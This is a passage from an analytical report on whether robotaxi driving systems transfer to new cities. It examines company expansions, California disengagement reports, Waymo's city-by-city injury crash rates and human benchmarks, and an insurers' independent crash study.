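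Wayve's plans elsewhere also rely on supervision. Its German centre in Stuttgart focuses on driver assistance, according to GTAI's *British AI Automated Driving Firm Expands to Germany* (2025). News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) said a ride trial would begin in Tokyo by the end of 2026.

### Chinese companies at home and abroad

Baidu has run driverless taxis in Wuhan since 2022. By February 2025, its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, no longer had a human operator in any of its cars in mainland China, and that October it was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. It is the only service outside the United States to reach a scale similar to Waymo's. Pony.ai was charging for driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen by the end of 2025, and WeRide ran driverless cars in Beijing and Guangzhou. All three companies have run driverless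 cars in large Chinese cities with different layouts and traffic.

Other developers have also expanded abroad. WeRide started carrying passengers in Abu Dhabi in 2021 with safety staff on board, and began driverless commercial rides there with Uber in November 2025. Baidu's local partner received a driverless permit for Abu Dhabi the same month, and Baidu got permission to test without drivers in Dubai in January 2026. Pony.ai was testing in Dubai and Doha with people in the cars.

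Abu Dhabi is the clearest case of a driverless service moving to another country, which meant WeRide had to deal with new signs, laws and driving habits. The move took four years, and the service began in a small part of the city. The Gulf is also relatively easy for a Chinese system because it has wide modern roads, almost no snow and traffic on the right, as in mainland China. The case therefore supports the claim that WeRide's system transfers with adaptation and tight limits.

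Hong Kong is a harder test in one respect, because traffic there drives on the left. In November 2024, Baidu received the territory's first licence to test self-driving cars. It started on Lantau Island with up to ten vehicles, each with a backup operator. WeRide and Pony.ai chose supervised testing for their taxis in Singapore, where traffic also drives on the left.

By the end of 2025, no company had expanded a driverless taxi service from a country that drives on one side of the road to a place that drives on the other. WeRide had made that move only with a shuttle bus, which began running without a safety officer at a Singapore resort in July 2025. The lack of taxis may be due more to regulators than to the driving systems. Hong Kong, Singapore and London have been cautious about permits, and Wang and colleagues' mirrored map of Singapore suggests that the side of the road alone explains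 little of the difficulty. The lack of taxis also fits the idea that concept shift is harder to handle than covariate shift.

Activity in Europe has so far been mostly plans and small trials. WeRide has a permit to run without drivers in a valley near Zurich, Pony.ai has permission to test in Luxembourg, and Baidu has partners in Switzerland, Germany and Britain. No operator had completed the first stage of London's permit by September 2026, so Baidu can't yet have been carrying passengers there without a driver.

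The Chinese companies publish total rides and mileage far more readily than the number of crashes or human takeovers in each city. Their launches are good evidence that companies other than Waymo can repeat the process of mapping a city, getting approval and removing the driver, but they provide little evidence of how well the cars drove when they first arrived.

### Zoox and Nuro

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel. It tested for years near its headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area but first opened to the public in Las Vegas, in September 2025. It took its first public riders in San Francisco that November. Both services were free and covered limited areas. Zoox was also testing in Austin, Miami, Seattle and other cities, using ordinary cars with people behind the wheel. Two cities are too few to show whether launches are getting easier.

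Nuro once ran driverless delivery vehicles in parts of Texas and California. It now supplies its driving system to other companies, and in 2025 it agreed to equip at least 20,000 Lucid cars for Uber, starting in the Bay Area. California's disengagement reports provide more information about Nuro's testing than its launches do.

### Does doing without maps help?

Detailed maps take work to make and update, so a company that doesn't need them should be able to enter a new city sooner. Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* makes this argument, saying that the company's technology can "scale easily to new roads and cities". The evidence supports it for supervised driving. No company that relies on detailed maps has driven in close to 500 cities, and FSD works for customers across whole countries.

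The advantage hasn't shown up in driverless service. In 2026, Waymo opened to its first public riders in ten new cities, while Tesla, which began the year in one city, added six or seven. Mapping probably isn't the slowest part of a launch, since any company also needs vehicles, depots, permits and evidence that its system is safe enough to operate without supervision. Driving without a map may make that evidence harder to gather, because the system has to infer from its sensors what a mapped car already has stored.

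Companies without maps also adapt to new places, but in other ways. Wayve collected 500 hours of driving in America, and Tesla uses its customers' recordings and restricts where its robotaxis go. Neither company has yet shown that it can remove the human supervisor from the car without some form of local adaptation.

The table separates places where passengers rode without staff in the car from those where a staff member was on board. The dates differ because some companies disclose much less than others, and the Chinese fleets have probably grown since.

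| Company | Detailed maps? | Driverless passenger service | With a human in the car | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Yes | San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Houston until October 2023 | Phoenix, Dallas and Houston in 2024 | Closed since December 2024 |
| Tesla | No | Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami, Orlando, Tampa; probably San Antonio | Robotaxis in the Bay Area; customers' cars in North America, nine EU countries and elsewhere | November 2026 |
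| Wayve | No | None | Passenger service in London; test drives in more than 500 cities | September 2026 |
| Baidu | Yes | Wuhan and other mainland Chinese cities | Hong Kong | End of 2025 |
| WeRide | Yes | Beijing, Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi; a resort shuttle bus in Singapore | Taxis in Singapore and Riyadh | End of 2025 |
| Pony.ai | Yes | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen | Tests in Dubai, Doha and Luxembourg | End of 2025 |
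| Zoox | Yes | Las Vegas, San Francisco | Tests in Austin, Miami, Seattle and other cities | End of 2025 |
| Nuro | Yes | None | Tests in the Bay Area | End of 2025 |

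## What can disengagement reports tell us about new cities?

Companies rarely say how often a human had to take over when their cars first drove in a new city. From 2014 to 2026, California made them count disengagements during testing. The counts include the early supervised driving that would best show whether a driving policy transfers, but they don't show which city the car was in.

### What companies had to report

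*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, applied to every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads. A takeover counted as a disengagement if the technology had detected a failure, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car with no driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

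Once a year, companies filed the California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, with one row for each disengagement. Each row included the date, the vehicle's identification number, who or what initiated the disengagement, and a plain-language description of the cause, such as weather or roadworks. The "location" column had six possible answers: interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility. Companies also listed how many automated miles each vehicle drove each month.

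A takeover on a San Francisco street therefore looked the same as one on a San Diego street, unless the company chose to name the place in its description. Even then, nobody could calculate a rate for either city, because the mileage had no location. San Francisco's county transportation authority told the state that assessing safety requires rates of events, not only the number (SFCTA, 2025). Someone who knew where each vehicle was based could use the identification numbers to match events to miles, but companies didn't have to report where their vehicles were based.

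Claims Journal reported in 2020 that Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, so its 2019 average of 12,221 miles per disengagement is the closest thing to a figure for a single city. Waymo's average of 13,219 miles combined San Francisco with suburbs such as Mountain View. Comparing the two averages can't separate the effect of the place from the effect of the company, and Cruise had no other Californian city to compare with San Francisco.

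Peer-reviewed studies have the same limit. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (2025) analyses disengagements and mileage from the 2019 to 2022 reports. An earlier paper by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak has "where" in its title, but the reports' location column records only the type of road. No peer-reviewed study appears to have used the reports to compare one system's performance in different cities.

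### The miles left out

Test cars drove more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) lists 4,498,066 miles for the year before, of which 552,895 were driverless. Driverless testing then rose to 4.192 million miles, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rise in driverless miles accounts for about 80% of the increase in total test miles.

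The reports cover only testing, so they leave out commercial service, which runs under a separate deployment permit. The Assembly's paper puts Waymo's mileage from 2023 to September 2025 at 61.5 million. All companies together reported about 22.6 million test miles in the three years to November 2025, including the 9,068,861 miles for 2022–23 in The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). So even if Waymo had driven all of those test miles, the reports would omit almost 39 million of its miles.

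The reports also leave out driving in other states, which have 12 of the 15 cities where Waymo has launched. They exclude systems below level 3 too, including the supervised version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, so they can't be used to test Tesla's claim that its customers' cars can drive anywhere.

These exclusions can make a company look worse as it improves. Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). In the year to November 2025, it averaged 19,234, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The average fell by about a third even though Waymo had removed the drivers from its San Francisco cars in the meantime. It is more likely that Waymo had moved its well-practised driving into the commercial service, leaving new places, vehicles and software for the test fleet, than that its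 system had got worse.

### A worse rate from the same software

Suppose a company spends a year testing in a quiet suburb, where its cars average 10,000 miles per disengagement. It then moves half its testing to a hilly town with narrow streets, where they average 1,000. The last row shows what would happen if the company also improved its software enough to double both averages.

| | Suburb | Hilly town | Miles per disengagement overall |
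|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200,000 miles, 20 disengagements | no testing | 10,000 |
| Second year, same software | 100,000 miles, 10 disengagements | 100,000 miles, 100 disengagements | 1,818 |
| Second year, better software | 100,000 miles, 5 disengagements | 100,000 miles, 50 disengagements | 3,636 |

With the same software, the published figure falls by 82%. With software that is twice as good everywhere, it still falls by 64%. The general formula is:

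overall miles per disengagement = 1 ÷ Σ (wᵢ / Mᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of miles driven in place *i*, and Mᵢ is the average distance between disengagements there. The hardest place dominates the sum, so a modest change in where a fleet drives can affect the sum more than a large change in driving performance.

A separate figure for the town would remove this problem, but even a poor one wouldn't show that the system had failed to transfer. As with the Boston planner in Singapore, the town might be harder for any system, including one trained there. A robotaxi company could help settle this by reporting how much its disengagement rate there improved after training on local data.

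### Nuro's fall from 2,044 to 646

Nuro, which supplies the driving system for Uber's planned robotaxis, had one of the sharpest recent declines. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives these figures from the state's data:

| | Automated test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

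Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against a ballot measure backed by Uber, claimed in a headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. That doesn't follow from Nuro's average of 646 miles between disengagements. If disengagements came at random, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles.

The decline is too large to be ordinary chance, though, unless a single fault recurred many times and inflated the count. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, but it had 244.

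Nuro may have moved some of its testing to harder streets. If half its miles were still on the old roads, at 2,044 miles per disengagement, and the other half averaged about 380, that would explain the whole decline without any change in the software. The company was also preparing to put its system into Lucid cars, so it may have been testing unfamiliar hardware or attempting manoeuvres it had avoided before. The software may also have got worse. Or Nuro could have told its test drivers to intervene sooner, or classified more of their interventions as necessary for safety.

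Another possibility is that Nuro moved easier driving out of the count. It also has a permit for driverless testing, and Consumer Watchdog's figures seem to cover only cars with a safety driver. The totals for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro add up to almost all the supervised miles in the state that year. If Nuro stopped using safety drivers on its easiest routes, the average for its remaining supervised cars would fall.

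The written descriptions might favour one of these explanations, for instance if most of the disengagements involved the same component. But the reports would not show how many miles Nuro drove on each kind of street, or with each vehicle model or software version. Nuro's miles per disengagement also changed a lot in earlier years, from 2,022 in 2019 to 5,034 in 2020, when it had only 11 disengagements.

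### The companies' objections

Companies have criticised the disengagement rate for years. Waymo said in 2021 that its testing covered so many vehicles, software versions and environments that the rate couldn't predict real-world performance. Cruise's Kyle Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements meaningfully signal whether a car is ready for commercial service. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that the measure gave test drivers an "odd incentive" not to switch the system on. That would distort a new city's record in particular, since a driver who knows that the car handles a junction badly can avoid a disengagement by driving through it manually.

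Still, the companies publicized the figures when they were favorable. A year after Vogt's criticism, Cruise announced on its blog that it had averaged one "reportable disengagement" per 28,520 miles and had none in the last three months of 2020, as Crowe reported. Cruise itself decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety and were therefore reportable. The transport lawyer Jim McPherson thought some of the companies' objections to the figures were valid and others disingenuous, since the companies could have explained each disengagement more fully and didn't.

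The best defence of disengagement reports was that companies weren't required to report anything better. Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. From 2021, federal rules required companies to report crashes, but test drivers are there to prevent crashes, so crash reports leave out most of the mistakes a system makes during supervised testing.

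That defence supports publishing the figures but not using them to rank companies. In 2020, Toyota reported a disengagement every 2.4 miles and Waymo one every 29,945. Toyota's system was surely much weaker, but a gap of more than 12,000 times probably also reflects differences in what the companies tested and counted.

### The replacement in 2026

The first draft of California's new rules, in 2024, would have kept disengagement reports and made them monthly, according to a letter from San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024). The final rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, abolished the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. It also describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, although the rule's definition covered only failures and takeovers required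 for safety. If the department read the definition that broadly, companies may well have interpreted it differently from one another.

Companies testing with a driver now report a takeover only if it was a response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must report these failures even if a simulation predicts that no harm would have followed, which closes one loophole. But the definition may exclude the mistakes that matter most in a new city, because a car can misunderstand a local convention, and its driver can take over, when every component may have worked as designed. SFMTA (2025) objected that the new term was "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than "disengagement".

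The new reports give the latitude and longitude of each failure to four decimal places, or within about 11 metres, which is enough to identify the street. But the mileage form, California DMV's *Vehicles Miles Traveled Reporting Template* (2025), still records only the permit, vehicle, period and miles, not the location. Analysts could therefore count failures in San Diego but not calculate the failure rate per mile there.

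San Francisco had asked for mileage by county and large city. SFMTA said the department declined without comment and that the omission "profoundly limited" useful safety comparisons. An earlier California bill would have required mileage by municipality and coordinates for each disengagement, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 3061* (2024).

Companies must also report hard braking during tests, with coordinates, but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. SFMTA points out that San Francisco has virtually no such roads apart from freeways. San Francisco would therefore appear in the reports to have almost no hard braking compared with any suburb with faster roads, regardless of how the cars drove.

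Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), but the last published disengagement reports end in November 2025. Neither system appears to cover the months in between, including those when Waymo finished preparing San Diego, its newest Californian city, for driverless service. As of early December, the department doesn't appear to have published any of the monthly data.

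### How much a city column would add

Adding the city to the mileage form would make comparisons between cities possible, but they would be imprecise for the best systems. At Waymo's 2025 average, the 50,000 test miles that California requires before a first driverless permit would produce between two and three disengagements. A system that disengaged twice as often in a new city would have about five. But a system that performed as well there as elsewhere would still have five or more about one time in eight, so the count alone couldn't show whether the system was worse in the new city.

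A large drop in performance in a new city would be obvious. If Waymo's system started at a fortieth of its usual level, as Wayve's seems to have done in America, it would have about 100 disengagements in those 50,000 miles. City-level reports could therefore rule out such a drop within weeks of a company's arrival, provided the company counted takeovers the same way everywhere.

Existing disengagement reports are useful for checking how much a company tests in California and for finding individual failures that it chose to describe. A very large improvement over several years, such as Zoox's rise from 1,627 miles per disengagement in 2020 to 60,682 in 2025, is also some evidence of progress. But none of that progress can be attributed to a particular city, so the reports give no direct evidence for or against a system's ability to work in new cities.

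## Do crash rates hold up from one city to the next?

Unlike disengagement reports, crash data can be compared between cities, because Waymo publishes its rider-only mileage for several of them. But crash rates describe the service after any local adaptation, so they don't show how well the system would drive in a new city without it.

### What companies have to report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes. The rule, called the Standing General Order, applies if the automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash.

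At first, companies had to report almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot and cars struck by the arm of a parking gate. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved no other vehicle, or began with the automated car hitting something. No human crash records follow the same rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers.

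The change did not affect crashes with injuries, which companies must report under both versions. Waymo counts an injury crash whenever anyone involved reports being hurt, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, no matter who was at fault.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate crash rates by city.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

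Waymo calculates a human crash rate for each city from police records of injury crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It divides the number of passenger vehicles in those crashes by the miles people drove on the same kinds of road. It counts vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for both of them. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would cut the human rate almost in half and make Waymo look worse than it is.

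Waymo then makes two adjustments. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the recorded rate to allow for them. It also gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often than in quiet suburbs. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and, in simplified form, calculates:

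human benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in cell i × recorded human crash rate in cell i) ÷ (1 − 0.32)

When Waymo introduced the weighting in 2024, it raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, or by 29%.

Both adjustments make Waymo look better, but they correct real biases. The first is less certain, because the 32% under-reporting rate is a national estimate and Waymo acknowledges that the rate may differ between cities. Without that correction, Waymo's latest figures would show 49% rather than 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, and 85% rather than 90% fewer in San Francisco.

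The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still be less safe than a careful human. Robotaxis often travel empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. Teoh and colleagues studied crashes involving 64 driverless Waymo cars and found that 31 of the cars had nobody inside. But empty cars probably explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Airbag deployment depends much less on whether anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

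### Safer than local drivers, or as safe as in Phoenix?

Waymo's analysis covered more than 270 million rider-only miles in five cities by the end of June 2026. Overall, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The crash rates in this table run through June, but the mileage comes from Waymo's previous release and runs through March. The last column shows what the reduction would be if Waymo's rate were 0.70 in every city.

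| City | Miles by March 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction at a rate of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 64% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 72% |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 78% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 89% |

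Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than local drivers in all five cities, but the percentage reductions don't show whether the cars are as safe in a new city as in Phoenix. Atlanta's reduction is larger than Phoenix's, even though Waymo's crash rate is 45% higher in Atlanta, because the human benchmark there is more than three times Phoenix's.

The last column shows that if Waymo's cars crashed at the same rate everywhere, the reductions would still run from 64% to 90%, almost the same range as the real ones. Most of the variation in Waymo's headline percentages therefore comes from differences in the human benchmarks, either in how people drive or in how the police record their crashes.

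Shahan (2025), in *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, was struck by how similar the results were across cities. Waymo's crash rates do vary much less between cities than the human benchmarks. Waymo's highest rate is 1.7 times its lowest, while the highest benchmark is 3.4 times the lowest.

Some of the remaining variation must be chance. The March figures imply 156 injury crashes in the five cities, an average of 0.71 per million miles. If the true rate were the same in every city, chance would produce differences at least this large about one time in four. Los Angeles is the most likely exception. Its rate was 59% higher than Phoenix's, with a 95% range of 6% to 140%, but this is the most striking of ten possible pairs of cities, and with that many pairs a gap this large is more likely to appear by chance. For crashes in which an airbag deployed,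 Los Angeles had a slightly lower rate than Phoenix (0.27 against 0.32).

Neither comparison is a perfect test of generalisation. If Atlanta's streets are harder for everyone, a higher crash rate there doesn't mean the system transferred badly. The human benchmark allows for local difficulty, much as a locally trained planner did in the Boston and Singapore experiments. But people also crash for reasons that don't apply to a robotaxi, such as drinking or looking at a phone. The benchmark is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's crash rates in the two cities are almost the same. The higher benchmark doesn't mean San Francisco's streets are 3.4 times as hard for Waymo's software.

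Waymo's crash rate also depends on how other people drive. Almost half of its injury crashes through March 2026 were rear-end collisions. The earlier crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied included 15 two-vehicle rear-end collisions, and the Waymo car was hit from behind in 13 of them. Waymo's rate would therefore rise in a city where people follow too closely, even if its own cars drove as they do in Phoenix.

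### What seven crashes can show

Atlanta is the newest city with a published rate. Waymo left it out of the comparison at the end of 2025 because its cars had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 they had driven 8.6 million miles in the city, and a rate of 0.81 injury crashes per million miles implies about seven such crashes.

Atlanta has had so few crashes that one or two more would noticeably change its rate. If crashes occur independently, the 95% range for Atlanta's true rate is roughly 0.33 to 1.67 crashes per million miles. The whole range is far below the human benchmark of 6.44, but it runs from about 40% below Phoenix's rate to three times Phoenix's rate.

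CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its results had "reached statistical significance in Atlanta". That means the cars are safer than Atlanta's human drivers, but not necessarily that they are as safe there as in Waymo's other cities.

Showing that they are as safe takes many more miles. Suppose the usual rate is 0.67, as in San Francisco, and the rate in a new city is *r* times as high. Analysts want a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the new city is no worse, and catches the problem 80% of the time when it is. A standard approximation gives the number of crashes they should expect at the usual rate before the test is good enough:

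crashes expected at the usual rate = ((1.645 + 0.84√r) ÷ (r − 1))²

For a doubling (r = 2), this comes to about 8 crashes, or 12 million miles at 0.67 crashes per million miles. An exact calculation, which allows for crashes coming in whole numbers, gives about 13.5 million miles. Detecting a 50% increase would take 43 million miles, more than Austin and Atlanta combined had by March 2026. By contrast, Waymo would need less than a million miles to show that a service with a rate of 0.67 was safer than Atlanta's human drivers.

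Waymo's mileage in Atlanta grew by about 3.2 million miles between March and June. At that pace, it would have passed 12 million around October 2026, about 16 months after the service opened. So if Waymo's injury crash rate were twice as high in a new city as elsewhere, outsiders might need more than a year to find out.

Crashes with serious injuries are rarer, so the figures for a single city are less reliable. Through March 2026, Waymo listed a 100% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, Austin and Los Angeles, meaning it had none. In Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 such crashes over the same distance, and there is about a 29% chance that cars crashing at the human rate would have none. The Los Angeles result is much stronger evidence, because human drivers would be expected to have about eight.

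### Are a city's first miles worse than its later ones?

If Waymo's cars are less safe in unfamiliar cities, their crash rates should start high and fall. Waymo publishes only cumulative figures, but subtracting one release from a later one gives the figures for the period between them. In Phoenix, for example, a rate of 0.74 injury crashes per million miles over 28.3 million miles implies 21 crashes by December 2024. The total had reached 46 by March 2026, so 25 happened over the next 52.2 million miles.

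This table uses the same method for all five cities, with the earliest release that has a usable rate for each. The earlier period ends in December 2024 for Phoenix and San Francisco, September 2025 for Los Angeles and Austin, and March 2026 for Atlanta. The September 2025 figures come from Waymo's release for that month. The later period ends in March 2026 for every city except Atlanta, where it ends in June 2026.

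| City | Earlier period | Rate | Later period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 21 crashes in 28.3 million miles | 0.74 | 25 in 52.2 million | 0.48 |
| San Francisco | 14 in 16.0 million | 0.87 | 33 in 51.0 million | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles | 23 in 25.5 million | 0.90 | 24 in 26.3 million | 0.91 |
| Austin | 4 in 6.3 million | 0.63 | 7 in 9.5 million | 0.74 |
| Atlanta | 5 in 5.4 million | 0.93 | 2 in 3.2 million | 0.62 |

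The crash rate fell in three cities and rose slightly in two. When the comparisons within each city are combined, the earlier rate is about 24% higher than the later one, with a 95% range from 10% lower to 70% higher. That rules out an early rate that was typically double the later one, but not one that was moderately higher. The counts could be off by one or two because Waymo rounds its rates and sometimes reclassifies old crashes.

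Even a clear fall in crash rates wouldn't prove that the cars had adapted to a city, because Waymo was improving its software everywhere. Phoenix, Waymo's oldest city, had the largest fall of any city with more than a handful of crashes. The fall in San Francisco is probably due in part to Waymo including more of the Bay Area in its figures for the city. The human benchmark there dropped from 8.04 to 7.25 over the same period. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo's performance hardly changed, going from 89% fewer injury crashes to 90% fewer.

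Comparing a new city with established ones over the same months avoids most of this, because the cars should have had similar software. Through September 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin had four injury crashes in 6.3 million miles, almost all driven that year. In the first nine months of 2025, its cars in Phoenix and San Francisco had 32 in 51.0 million miles. Both rates are 0.63 per million miles.

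Atlanta's injury crash rate was somewhat higher, at 0.93 through March 2026, compared with 0.65 for the other four cities over the last six months of that period. Atlanta had five injury crashes. At a rate of 0.65, it would be expected to have three or four, and five or more would occur by chance about one time in four.

The data give no clear sign that Waymo's cars are less safe when they are new to a city, although four crashes in Austin and five in Atlanta are a small sample. The data also can't isolate the first miles in a city, because an average over 5 or 6 million miles would hide a bad first 100,000. The only data from that early stage are in a release through March 2025, when Waymo had driven a small distance in Atlanta without any reportable crash.

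### The insurers' study

The best outside check on Waymo's analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. It published a summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026, along with the full paper by Teoh and colleagues.

The three researchers used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, so the 1,692 records covered only 977 incidents. The researchers removed incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without an actual crash, which left 736. They then judged from the written descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They kept the doubtful cases, which counts against the companies, and ended up with 159 crashes,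 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
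| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% above the human rate, but that result is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. The 95% range for its true rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the result is very weak evidence of how safe the cars were in Austin.

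The San Francisco result is more puzzling, because Waymo reports its largest reduction there while the Institute found a much smaller one. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash. The Institute's data stop in 2024 and include less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's latest release. They also include crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's headline figures cover injuries.

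But Waymo's release for the period through December 2024 also gave a rate for crashes reported to the police, which allows a closer comparison:

| City | Waymo's crash rate, as Waymo counts it | Waymo's crash rate, as the Institute counts it | Human rate, Waymo's benchmark | Human rate, the Institute's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.12 | 1.10 | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 2.31 | 1.56 | 8.11 | 2.40 |

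In Phoenix, the benchmarks are almost the same, but Waymo counted about 60 of its own crashes and the Institute counted only 31. Waymo included every crash that police were or might have been investigating, however minor, so the Institute's figure (76% fewer crashes) is more favourable than Waymo's own (56% fewer).

In San Francisco, the Institute again counted fewer Waymo crashes than Waymo did, but its benchmark for human drivers was less than a third of Waymo's. Waymo's cars had 4% fewer crashes than human drivers if we compare Waymo's count with the Institute's benchmark, and 81% fewer if we compare the Institute's count with Waymo's benchmark.

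The gap between the benchmarks comes partly from the areas they cover. The Institute used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, because federal mileage data come in that form. Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busiest parts of San Francisco. It better matches where Waymo's cars drove, which was mostly within the city itself.

Incomplete police records are probably another reason for the low figure in San Francisco. Waymo says that California's records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. Missing these crashes makes human drivers in San Francisco look safer than they are. The Institute's data fit Waymo's account, with injuries in 53% of the recorded human crashes around San Francisco and 29% of those in Phoenix. Arizona's lower threshold for reporting damage, $300 compared with California's $1,000, also explains some of that difference.

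Comparing only injury crashes avoids much of this problem. In the Institute's data, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix, 76% fewer in San Francisco and 78% fewer in Los Angeles. These figures are based on only seven, five and two Waymo crashes respectively, but they give no reason to think Waymo did much worse in San Francisco than elsewhere.

In the same study, Waymo's crash rate fell by about 40% in both Phoenix and San Francisco between 2023 and 2024. Waymo had already been driving without humans in Phoenix for years, so the similar fall there suggests that better software mattered more than familiarity with San Francisco. However, the 2023 rates are based on only 16 crashes across the two cities.

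The Institute's analysis is independent, but its mileage data came from Waymo. The companies also wrote the crash descriptions, some of which are heavily redacted. Teoh and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet launched.

### Where there are no rates

Waymo has published no crash rates for the ten cities it has opened to riders since late 2025. It would need to drive about 12 million miles in each city before outsiders could reliably detect a doubling in injury crashes there. If Waymo published one combined rate for all ten, outsiders could tell sooner whether the new cities as a group have a higher crash rate than the old ones, although the average could hide a high rate in one city.

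The five cities with crash rates also get almost no snow. Denver will be the first real test of how winter affects Waymo's crash rate, but only if Waymo publishes separate figures for the city.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful rate. The crash figures also omit traffic violations that don't result in a crash.

For other companies, outsiders often have crash data but no mileage. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, including 32 in San Francisco, five in Austin and one in Phoenix. The researchers want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also say reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

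## Which failures came to light in new places?

Some mistakes that don't appear in crash rates, such as driving past a stopped school bus, become public through recalls. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can carry out a recall by changing the cars' software or restricting where they drive, often before it files the paperwork. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it recalled its cars over four kinds of failure: those involving school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

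Waymo's school-bus and flood failures drew attention in Atlanta, Austin and San Antonio, which it had entered fairly recently. The failures may be evidence that its system transfers badly, but they may also come from faults that the cars would have had anywhere and that came to light in the new cities.

### Failures a place causes and failures it reveals

The number of failures on record in a city is roughly:

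recorded failures = miles driven × encounters per mile × chance of failing per encounter × chance that someone records it

A city causes a failure if the same software is more likely to fail there than elsewhere each time it encounters a given situation, such as a stopped school bus. Local signals might mean something different there, for example. If the cars encounter the situation more often but are no more likely to fail each time, the city contributes to the failure, but the fault was already in the software. More miles or more cameras only reveal the fault.

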